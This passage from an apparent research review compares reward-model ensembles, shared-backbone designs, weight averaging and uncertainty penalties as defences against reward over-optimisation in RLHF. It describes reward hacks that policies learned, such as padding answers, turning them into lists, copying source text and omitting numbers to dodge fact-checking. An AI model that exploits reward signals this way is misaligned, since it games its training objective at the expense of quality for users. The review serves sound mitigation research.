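Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, a policy of 7 billion and a gold model of 8 billion. Over-optimisation still occurred with their four-member ensembles, whether they took the minimum reward or penalised variance. They acknowledge that a gold model's labels are more consistent than human ones, which would leave fewer errors specific to individual members for an ensemble to remove. They also list the KL penalty as a separate method, so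 they may not have tested it together with an ensemble, the combination that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues blame over-optimisation on responses unlike anything in the training data. They classified a response as unfamiliar if it contained a word or word fragment that a model of the training data predicted would not occur at that point. The proxy reward model picked the better response in 75.9% of familiar pairs but only 58.1% of unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues, whose findings on ensembles are less favourable, to argue that all members of an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar responses. The lower accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is consistent with this, but one proxy's accuracy cannot show whether several proxies make the same mistakes.

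Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would also help when developers keep collecting new preferences during training. Wolf and colleagues, one of whom co-authored the original study, tested this in nearly the same setting, with Pythia reward models and the same gold model. After each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses and trained a new reward model. Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked better than either.

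Their ensembles improved when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round, both the mean and the minimum approached the performance of the single model trained on pooled data. Because each member came from a different round, these ensembles had more varied training data than Coste and colleagues' did. This variety did not make up for splitting the comparisons between members, at least with the smaller models.

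The test closest to ordinary practice comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained five reward models of 8 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, including AlpacaFarm's human labels, and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then judged the policy's responses against those of the larger GPT-4o. The table shows when each method's win rate peaked and how high it got:

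| Reward | Training step at the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Penalised mean, λ = ½ | 896 | 47.8% |

All three ensembles, with or without pessimism, delayed the decline by 40%, but none raised the peak by much, and two lowered it slightly. Training steps are also an imperfect measure of optimisation, because the peak would come later if the ensembles' scores moved the policy more slowly, even without any protection against errors. The ensembles were baselines for a new method, a single reward model that predicts its own uncertainty. That method peaked at 54.7%.

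Sun, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the reward models rose with label noise and on unfamiliar text, as it is supposed to. They reversed varying shares of the training labels, and separately gave the models mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Disagreement did not follow the amount of label noise, and it was about the same on unfamiliar text as on ordinary chat. Coste and colleagues had measured much higher variance with flipped labels, which suggests that the effect may not carry over from their 44-million-parameter models to 8-billion-parameter ones. Part of the explanation could also be that disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the five scores. Unless the models shared a zero point, differences between their arbitrary offsets could have hidden changes in real disagreement.

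## Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs: errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models that all started from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that sharing a pretrained model makes members too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by repeating the pretraining, and for two of their three tasks they trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. Separate pretraining improved the ensembles, but policies still exploited errors that the members shared.

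### Five pretraining runs at each size

The researchers pretrained T5, an openly available Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run's random seed determined the network's initial weights and which part of a large web corpus it was trained on. They then fine-tuned every pretrained network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five models, one from each pretraining run, while a seed ensemble consists of five models from the same run.

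The first task was TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving also used. The second, Helpfulness, had 44,000 human comparisons of an assistant's replies, half of which were used to train the reward models. In the third, XSum/NLI, the reward model judged whether a news article supported its summary. It was trained on individually labelled examples rather than comparisons.

For the two tasks with comparisons, the loss term that gives the members a shared zero point was 0.01·(r⁺ + r⁻)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between these scores, so for any one pair, training can bring their sum to zero without changing the predicted preference. Each member learns to score typical training responses near zero, whatever the prompt. The lowest of the five scores then reflects how a member rates the response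 rather than that member's offset.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones agreed with the human choice on 71.4% of TL;DR pairs and 69.2% of Helpfulness pairs, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

They differed more on the responses that one of them had selected. In the next table, one of the largest reward models picks the best of 64 summaries, and several models score the winner:

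| Model that scores the winner | Average summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Another from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One from a different pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain is 89% as large when measured by another model from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when measured by a model from a different run. If the scores were jointly Gaussian with equal variances, these percentages would be the correlations between two models' scores across the responses to a prompt. Part of each correlation comes from true quality, which all the models partly detect. If errors vary as much as quality does, as in the worked example, the correlation ρ between the errors is about 0.77 within a pretraining run and 0.52 between runs.

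Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the divergence to distribution shift, in which optimisation moves the policy away from the training data. For best-of-n, their results suggest a simpler explanation, that selecting from a fixed policy exposes disagreement that was there from the start. With two summaries to choose from, the other models' scores already reflect 90% and 76% of the gain, almost the same as with 64.

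Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training continued, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run. Reward models therefore disagree more, on average, about optimised responses, as pessimistic ensembles require.

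### Gains from averaging

The main measure of success was the win rate, which is how often the chosen response scored higher than one from the starting policy under a larger T5 reward model. The table gives win rates in percent for ensembles of the 3-billion-parameter models, using best of 64 on TL;DR and best of 32 on Helpfulness. Responses chosen by single models won 85.3% of the time on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness.

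| Rule | TL;DR, seed | TL;DR, pretrain | Helpfulness, seed | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The pretrain ensemble beat the seed ensemble under every rule. The rules differed little in performance, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall. Pessimism did slightly better only with smaller models on TL;DR. For instance, with pretrain ensembles of the smallest models, subtracting one standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

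Ordinary variance reduction explains the advantage of separate pretraining well. In the Gaussian model, averaging five members whose scores have correlation c multiplies the gain from selection by 1/√(0.2 + 0.8c). With the correlations above, this predicts an improvement of 5% for the seed ensemble and 11% for the pretrain ensemble, a ratio of 2.3. In the evaluator's scores, the pretrain ensemble's improvement over a single model was 2.2 times the seed ensemble's. For Helpfulness, the predicted ratio is 1.8 and the observed one is 1.7. Varying the pretraining thus made the reward models less correlated, roughly as feature subsetting does for trees, and apparently without making the individual members weaker. In the same Gaussian model, the mean is the best way to combine the members' scores, which is consistent with the minimum's poor results.

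Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The next table shows the evaluator's average score on Helpfulness when the reward came from the smallest models, which over-optimised most clearly:

| KL penalty | Single model | Seed, mean | Seed, minus one s.d. | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, minus one s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
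| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Scores in all five columns fall when the penalty drops to 0.025, but the pretrain ensemble with the plain mean falls least. Subtracting a standard deviation helped the seed ensemble at the two weaker penalties and hurt the pretrain ensemble at all three. The figures have no error bars, so the differences between rules may partly be due to chance. With larger reward models, the evaluator's scores showed no such decline for pretrain ensembles.

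However, the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, to compare responses as well. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, but this evaluation showed more over-optimisation than the first. After reinforcement learning, win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

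### Why Coste and colleagues saw more benefit from pessimism

Eisenstein and colleagues call their conclusions more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. Several design differences could explain this, but neither team varied them one at a time.

The most important difference is probably in the labels. Coste's gold model both labelled the training comparisons and judged the final responses, so any odd preference it had counted as correct. The T5 reward models, by contrast, could all learn human raters' bad habits, such as a preference for copied summaries. Coste's main experiments also added random label flips, which favour ensembles.

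The amount of optimisation also differed. Best of 64 corresponds to at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with 8.4 nats for Coste's 12,500 responses. A sample of only 64 responses will rarely include one that a single faulty model greatly overrates, so taking the ensemble's minimum score corrects little. Coste's reward models were also smaller, and pessimism helped Eisenstein's smaller models most.

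In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, while Coste tracked scores during a run. A policy partway through a run may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at its distance from the initial policy, so Coste's curves could understate how far a reward model can be exploited.

Despite these differences, the two studies agree on best-of-n, where averaging supplied most of the gain.

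### The reward hacks that survived

The T5 team then read the optimised outputs and counted some of the features that had changed. They trained one policy on the mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and others on its individual members.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they copied from the original post. The human data contained only a slight preference for length and copying.

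On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. A summary without figures contains fewer claims that a fact-checking model could reject, so the policy could raise its score by including less information. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every member led the policy to the same simple strategy.

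These hacks are real examples of the error in the worked example, where all five members overrated response C. The evidence is weaker for lists than for the other hacks. Only three of the five individual members drove the share of lists to about 50%, so the other two may have valued lists less. The published curves are for the plain mean, so they do not show whether using the minimum would have limited lists. On length and copying, the policies trained on individual members all moved in the same direction as the ensemble's, so a pessimistic rule has much less disagreement to use.

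Newer reward models have different biases from older ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. It compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems with incorrect ones. An older model favoured longer solutions, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalised length and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Members of an ensemble that mixed old and new models might therefore disagree about length. But all five models scored a wrong answer stated flatly above the same wrong answer with an admission of doubt, so disagreement between them would not expose that error.

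### Why members agree far from the data

Members can make the same large mistake even when each has learned a slightly different rule. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, and the members learned to add one point per 100 extra words, averaged across members, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the benefit actually stops after 200 extra words, an answer with 1,000 extra words has a true gain of 2 points, but the members' predicted gains have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives 9, subtracting half the variance gives 9.5, and taking the minimum of five members gives about 8.8 on average.

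In this example, disagreement between the members grows with distance from the data, but their shared error is eight times as large, so extra words keep raising both the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. Coste's variance penalty grows with the square of the length, so it eventually outweighs the gain, but only after 10,000 extra words.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the surviving hacks in a similar way. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the options are close, but underestimate it far from the training examples. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) illustrates this with a toy ensemble trained on two crescent-shaped classes of points. The ensemble is uncertain only along the border between the classes, however far a point lies from the data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) tests the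 opposite expectation, that members diverge on unfamiliar inputs because their shared training data constrain them less there. Both can be true of reward models. Members may disagree about most of the unusual responses, as the falling rank correlations suggest, while a policy optimised for high combined scores settles on the unusual responses that they all score highly.

Resampling the comparisons would not have removed these preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding list-favouring examples amounting to 0.7% of the data raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Each Helpfulness model was trained on about 22,000 comparisons, and 0.7% of that is 154. With that many such examples in the set, a bootstrap sample would contain 154 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The smallest count among five members would typically be about 140.

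Bootstrap samples can omit a pattern only if just a few comparisons support it. If three comparisons support it, each sample has a 5% chance of missing all three, and there is a 23% chance that at least one of five members does. With ten comparisons, the chance that at least one member misses them all is about one in 4,400. Bagging therefore protects against the influence of a few odd examples but not against a pattern that occurs throughout the dataset.

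Some shared preferences come from pretraining rather than from the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preferences, starting from either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. Each model then scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after that many.

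Five members built on Llama would share Llama's leaning, even if each were trained on different comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) documents a related effect, in which reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, regardless of their preference data. The five T5 runs used different seeds and text samples but the same architecture and corpus, so they probably share many biases from pretraining.

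Mixing model families would remove more of this shared error, but it did not stop over-optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which rewarded a policy with the average judgement of four models from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Because the experiment used a plain average and one of the four judges was the policy itself, a pessimistic rule with independent judges might still prevent over-optimisation.

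### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

Because members can agree about responses unlike anything they trained on, a natural remedy is to measure how unfamiliar a response is. Disagreement measures this only indirectly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data.

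*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a best-of-n method of this kind that needs only one reward model. It trains a second, smaller network to predict the activations of the reward model's tenth layer. The training examples are the policy's own responses to ordinary prompts, so they need no human labels. The smaller network's prediction error is small for responses like its training examples and large for unfamiliar ones. At selection time, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

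The researchers trained the small network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. Each cell gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, then the percentage at n = 512:

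| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. The paper's headline improvements of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the larger one compares the new method's peak with the old method's result at n = 512. At n = 512, the two methods differ by 9.6 percentage points.

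The method transferred only partly to the new tasks in the other two tests. The distance penalty still reduced the damage from a misleading reward model, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining the reward with the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination still lost 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts required a final answer in a set form, and in the paper's examples the penalty ranked answers lower when they lacked this form. One long, wrong answer without the required ending fell from first to 996th out of 1,000. A distance measure that detects the usual format would raise accuracy on such tests even if it could not detect good reasoning.

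The prediction target also matters. When the small network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Making the small network larger roughly halved its prediction error but lowered the accuracy of the selected answers, apparently because it had learned to predict well on unfamiliar responses too. *From Curiosity to Caution* does not compare the method with an ensemble or test it under reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to write bad answers that look familiar.

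Reward models can also disagree more about responses that are closer to their training data. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, the policies under stronger restraint wrote responses closer to the average of that data, yet the reward models disagreed more about them. This is weak evidence, because the experiment had only three conditions and a response can be close to the average of a dataset without resembling any example in it.

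The caution method has a more basic limit. Its accompanying proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features of a response and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. A summary twice as long as those in the training data would probably look unfamiliar, so the penalty could discourage it. But about one in twelve responses in the Helpfulness data was already a list. Each new list looks familiar on its own, so the penalty would do little to stop a policy from writing lists half the time.

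## Ensembles that share one backbone: heads, adapters, averaged weights and feature subsets

Separate pretraining made Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models less correlated, but few developers can afford to pretrain a network five times. Even an ordinary seed ensemble must keep every member in memory while the policy trains. Designs that need less compute and memory share one pretrained network, the backbone, and vary only a small part of the reward model. Any mistake the backbone makes about a response then affects every member.

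The trees in a random forest are correlated because they all learn from one dataset. Choosing each split from a random subset of the features reduces that correlation, and the same method might work for reward models that share a backbone.

### Hiding features from a reward model

A tree's features are usually separate facts, such as the number of rooms in a house, whereas a reward model's features are the coordinates of an embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands, that the backbone computes for a prompt x and response y. In the simplest design, a linear "head" turns the embedding f(x, y) into a score, r(x, y) = w·f(x, y). To imitate a random forest, a developer could give each head its own random subset of the coordinates.

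Whether this hides a property such as length depends on how the backbone encodes it. If a single coordinate held the response's length, giving each head a random half of the coordinates would hide length from about half the heads. With five heads, there would be a 97% chance that at least one lacked that coordinate, and one head that does not overrate long answers is enough to keep the minimum score for those answers from being too high.

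But a network can spread a property over many coordinates. Suppose that 1,000 coordinates each have a correlation of only 0.1 with length, and that the rest of their variation is independent. The best linear estimate of length from m of them has a squared correlation with the true length of 0.01m/(0.99 + 0.01m), which gives these correlations:

| Coordinates visible | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
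|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

A head that uses half the coordinates can measure length almost as well as one that uses them all, and two heads with no coordinates in common could both learn to reward length. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit each head to a few dozen coordinates or fewer. If the backbone also spreads information about quality across many coordinates, those heads would lose that information too.

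A developer could instead remove a different direction from the embedding for each member, such as the one that best predicts length for the first and one for some other property for the next. But a developer who knows which properties cause trouble can correct a single reward model for them, so random subsetting would be most useful against biases nobody has identified. All of this is an inference from how linear heads work. Researchers could test it by training heads on subsets of several sizes and measuring how strongly their errors correlate across the responses to each prompt.

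Dropout, which hides random coordinates, resembles feature subsetting. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a reward model that scores each response 20 times, with a different random mask on the last-layer embedding each time. These masks hid at most 10% of the coordinates, which would barely affect a head's ability to measure length in the example above. All 20 scores also come from the same weights, and training applied a fresh mask to every example, which encourages the network to give similar scores whichever coordinates are missing. A forest instead fits each tree to the features available to it. The dropout results are therefore weak evidence about what true feature subsetting would do.

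### Four cheap designs compared

*RewardUQ* compares dropout with three other designs. One uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, so training changes only a small number of weights.

| Design | What differs between members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | A two-layer network on a frozen backbone | 20 |
| LoRA adapters | Low-rank changes to the backbone, and a linear head | 8 |
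| Dropout | The hidden coordinates | 20 |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing: a formula gives the uncertainty of one head | 1 |

The backbones were either Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each design on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs.

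Every design produces a score and an uncertainty, which together give an interval around the score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The main measure adds points for confident correct predictions and subtracts points for confident wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, one confident mistake cancels about 2.3 confident successes. The measure is a useful test of a pessimistic ensemble because members that agree on a wrong answer produce confident mistakes.

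The Bayesian linear head usually scored highest, but the small heads beat it on one of the datasets. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of design. Designs with a frozen backbone did much better on Skywork than on plain Qwen3, where they did worse than designs that also trained the backbone. As model size increased, the number of confident correct predictions rose faster than the number of confident mistakes fell.

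Good features therefore seem to matter more than how the ensemble members are made to differ. However, 20 heads on a Skywork backbone also inherit whatever biases Skywork learned from its 26 million comparisons, and RewardBench would reveal those biases only if its pairs tested them. The researchers deliberately trained no policy, so their rankings may not predict which design best resists over-optimisation.

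Offsets between members can also distort the measure by widening both intervals, so a prediction can count as unconfident even when every member prefers the same response by the same margin.

### Several heads on one encoder

Ahmed and colleagues put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter encoder, trained the encoder along with the heads, and rewarded the policy with the lowest of the three scores. Under PPO, the policy's gold reward was similar to what it achieved with their three separate reward models. The shared-encoder model needed far less memory because each extra head adds only a few thousand weights.

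Sharing an encoder limits how much the heads' scores can differ. For two heads with weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the difference is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the shared encoder's embedding. If the encoder gives a correct and an incorrect answer nearly the same embedding, every head scores them almost equally, and combining the heads cannot separate them.

Full training would normally bring all heads on the same encoder's fixed features to the same solution, so their disagreement must come mostly from differences in random starting weights that training has not yet removed. Longer training should make the heads more alike, which could explain why the three heads needed only one epoch while the separate models needed three.

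*RewardUQ* trains its small heads with an extra loss term that keeps each head close to its own starting weights. The hyperparameter search kept this term for most backbones. The term keeps the heads different where the comparisons don't determine what they should learn, but every head still learns to prefer longer answers if the comparisons consistently favour them.

Bagging would be another way to keep the heads different with little extra compute. Its main drawback in earlier experiments was that each network trained on fewer distinct examples. With a shared encoder, each head could train on its own bootstrap sample while the encoder still learned from nearly all the comparisons. The heads' predictions would then differ because of sampling error instead of unfinished training, but the heads would still share any errors in the encoder.

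### Adapters pushed apart

LoRA adapters change the backbone, so members of a LoRA ensemble can differ more from each other than linear heads can. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into one reward model, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

Even so, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five adapters with different random starts gave unsatisfactory estimates of uncertainty. They blamed a lack of diversity and added a term to the loss to increase it. In each adapter, the matrix A selects r directions of the layer's input and B maps the result back to the layer's output. The new term stacks the five A matrices and favours a high value of

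(sum of the singular values)/(square root of the sum of their squares).

Suppose each A has r orthogonal rows of equal length. If all five matrices are identical, this ratio is √r. If all 5r rows are orthogonal to one another, it is √(5r), about 2.2 times as large. Since A determines which input features an adapter can use, the term works like learned feature subsetting.

It also has the same weakness, because adapters that use different directions can all respond to length if the backbone encodes length along many of them. Random rows in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal from the start, so the term probably does more to stop the adapters from converging than to drive them apart.

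Their training loss could also create disagreement unrelated to error. Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of the five scores instead of to each member separately. If one member's score for any response rises and another's falls by the same amount, neither the average nor this loss changes. The comparisons therefore don't directly limit how far the members can diverge.

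The diversity term did not visibly reduce accuracy. With a Llama 2 backbone of 7 billion parameters, test accuracy was 68.5% for one fully trained model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for a LoRA ensemble with the diversity term. With a much smaller OPT backbone, both ensembles reached 69.7%. The reported calibration errors are less helpful because they lie between 0.48 and 0.52 for every method, while a model that gave every pair a 50% probability would have an error of only about 0.2.

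The term did make disagreement rise more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Without it, disagreement rose steeply up to a KL divergence of 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of over-optimised policies at KL divergences of 50 to 100.

In the summarisation task, a policy that maximised the diverse ensemble's mean score still over-optimised badly. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the mean eliminated the over-optimisation across four seeds. Both policies used the diverse ensemble, so the comparison is evidence for pessimism but does not show how much the diversity term contributed. As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labelled the training comparisons, so the adapters had no biased human labels to learn from.

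### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. They take the last-layer embedding f of every response in the training comparisons and compute the matrix

M = λI + sum of f·fᵀ,

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new response is then

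U(x, y) = b·√(fᵀM⁻¹f),

with b setting the overall scale. U is small if the training responses varied a lot in the direction of f, and large if they did not. The proof that U bounds the error in the reward, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* uses nearly the same formula, but replaces the single embeddings with the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. For a fixed backbone, its result should be roughly proportional to the spread among many bagged heads. A developer who wants only that spread can therefore calculate it without training extra members.

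The formula for U does not use the labels once the embeddings are fixed, so it cannot detect a bias learned from the labels. It also assigns little uncertainty to kinds of variation that were common in training. Suppose one direction of the embedding measures length, and 90,000 training responses vary along it with a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, a response 10 standard deviations longer than average gets an uncertainty of 10b/√90,001, or about 0.03b, from its length. A response that moves one unit in a direction that never varied in training gets b, which is 30 times as much. The penalty would therefore do little to restrain a policy that keeps making its answers longer.

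Zhang and colleagues tested U in a gold-reward experiment with 7-billion-parameter reward models and 30% random label errors. They compared it with disagreement among three models of the same size and among three 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO. Anthropic HH is a set of conversations with an assistant.

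| Measure of uncertainty | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| U from one 7-billion model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7-billion models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Three 3-billion models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

Gleave and Irving found correlations of at most 0.36 for individual pairs. The figures here are probably so high because they compare averages over many responses, and two averages that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if neither is informative about a particular response. The poor result for the 3-billion-parameter models is more useful evidence. Using five of them did not solve the problem on TL;DR, so one larger reward model may be a better use of memory than several small ones.

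Their training method, AdvPO, also applies pessimism differently from an ordinary ensemble. Instead of penalising each response separately, it looks for the single set of head weights, within a plausible range, that is worst for the policy as a whole. If g is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, the cautious reward is

w·g − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

If two responses differ from the reference by equal amounts in opposite directions, a head that overrates one must underrate the other. The errors cancel on average, so AdvPO applies no penalty, whereas a per-response rule would penalise both. Differences that most responses share, such as greater length, do not cancel.

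For a test with human preference data, GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, and human annotators settled the cases where it called a tie or contradicted itself. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, then the percentage on which it lost:

| AdvPO's opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 31 – 20 | 75 – 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 36 – 25 | 55 – 39 |
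| Penalised ensemble, three 7-billion models | 29 – 22 | 60 – 33 |
| Penalised ensemble, five LoRA adapters | 66 – 19 | 84 – 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37 – 31 | 74 – 17 |

On TL;DR, the reference responses seem to have mattered more than the uncertainty estimate. AdvPO without reference responses lost to full AdvPO by about as much as plain PPO did. When PPO also used the reference responses, full AdvPO's lead over it shrank to 16 points on 100 prompts, with a standard error of nearly 10 points.

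The LoRA ensemble did worse against AdvPO than plain PPO did on both datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the success Zhai and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they tried two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reported the better one for each dataset.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights into one model, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. The members see the same comparisons in different orders, with slightly different training settings, and can start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run. Averaging works because shared pretraining keeps the models' weights close enough together that intermediate weights also perform well. Averaging the weights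 of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model.

In a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, but in a deep network the two differ. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain why averaging weights could help with wrong labels. Suppose each run learns some feature with probability p. A run that learns the feature detects it in one layer and gives it weight in the next, while other runs do neither. Averaging the scores of many runs keeps a fraction p of the feature's effect. Averaging the weights shrinks both layers by a factor of p, so only p² remains. If one run in five has memorised a particular wrong label, averaging scores leaves a fifth of the effect and averaging weights leaves one twenty-fifth. A rule that every run learns keeps its full effect either way.

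To test this, they swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from other policies, but for the pair of models they plot, all accuracies on that test are within about one percentage point of each other.

Bagging might strengthen the effect, because each wrong label would be missing from about 37% of the bootstrap samples. Even if every member memorised its entire sample, p would be at most 0.63 and p² at most 0.40. Ramé and colleagues did not resample their data, so they did not test this.

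Under reinforcement learning, a policy trained on the averaged weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single reward model. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training comparisons, so the test could not expose its biases. The researchers separately compared averaging weights with averaging scores, using only two models because of the cost, and averaging weights did better. Adding more models delayed the collapse of the reward, but going from six to ten did not raise its peak.

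Weight averaging gives up the two things that helped most in earlier reinforcement learning experiments. It produces a single score, so a pessimistic rule has no disagreement to penalise. A developer could keep the separate models to measure disagreement, but would then lose the memory saving. Weight averaging also requires shared pretraining, which rules out the separately pretrained members that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more accurate. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every member relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged model will probably do so too. In their simplified model, a feature that every member uses has p = 1, so averaging the weights leaves it at full strength while weakening features the members do not share.

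## Pessimism with independently trained members: offline reinforcement learning and split preference data

The most direct way to keep ensemble members from sharing errors is to train each one on its own targets or its own data. Researchers have tested separate targets mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour.

Each record in such a dataset contains a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. A network learns from these records to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimates. It tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates, often because the dataset barely covers them, and training collects no new data that could correct the error.

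A policy trained against a fixed reward model has the same problem. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat preference training as a one-step decision in which the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends. They note that over-optimisation is usually called "distribution shift" in the offline reinforcement learning literature.

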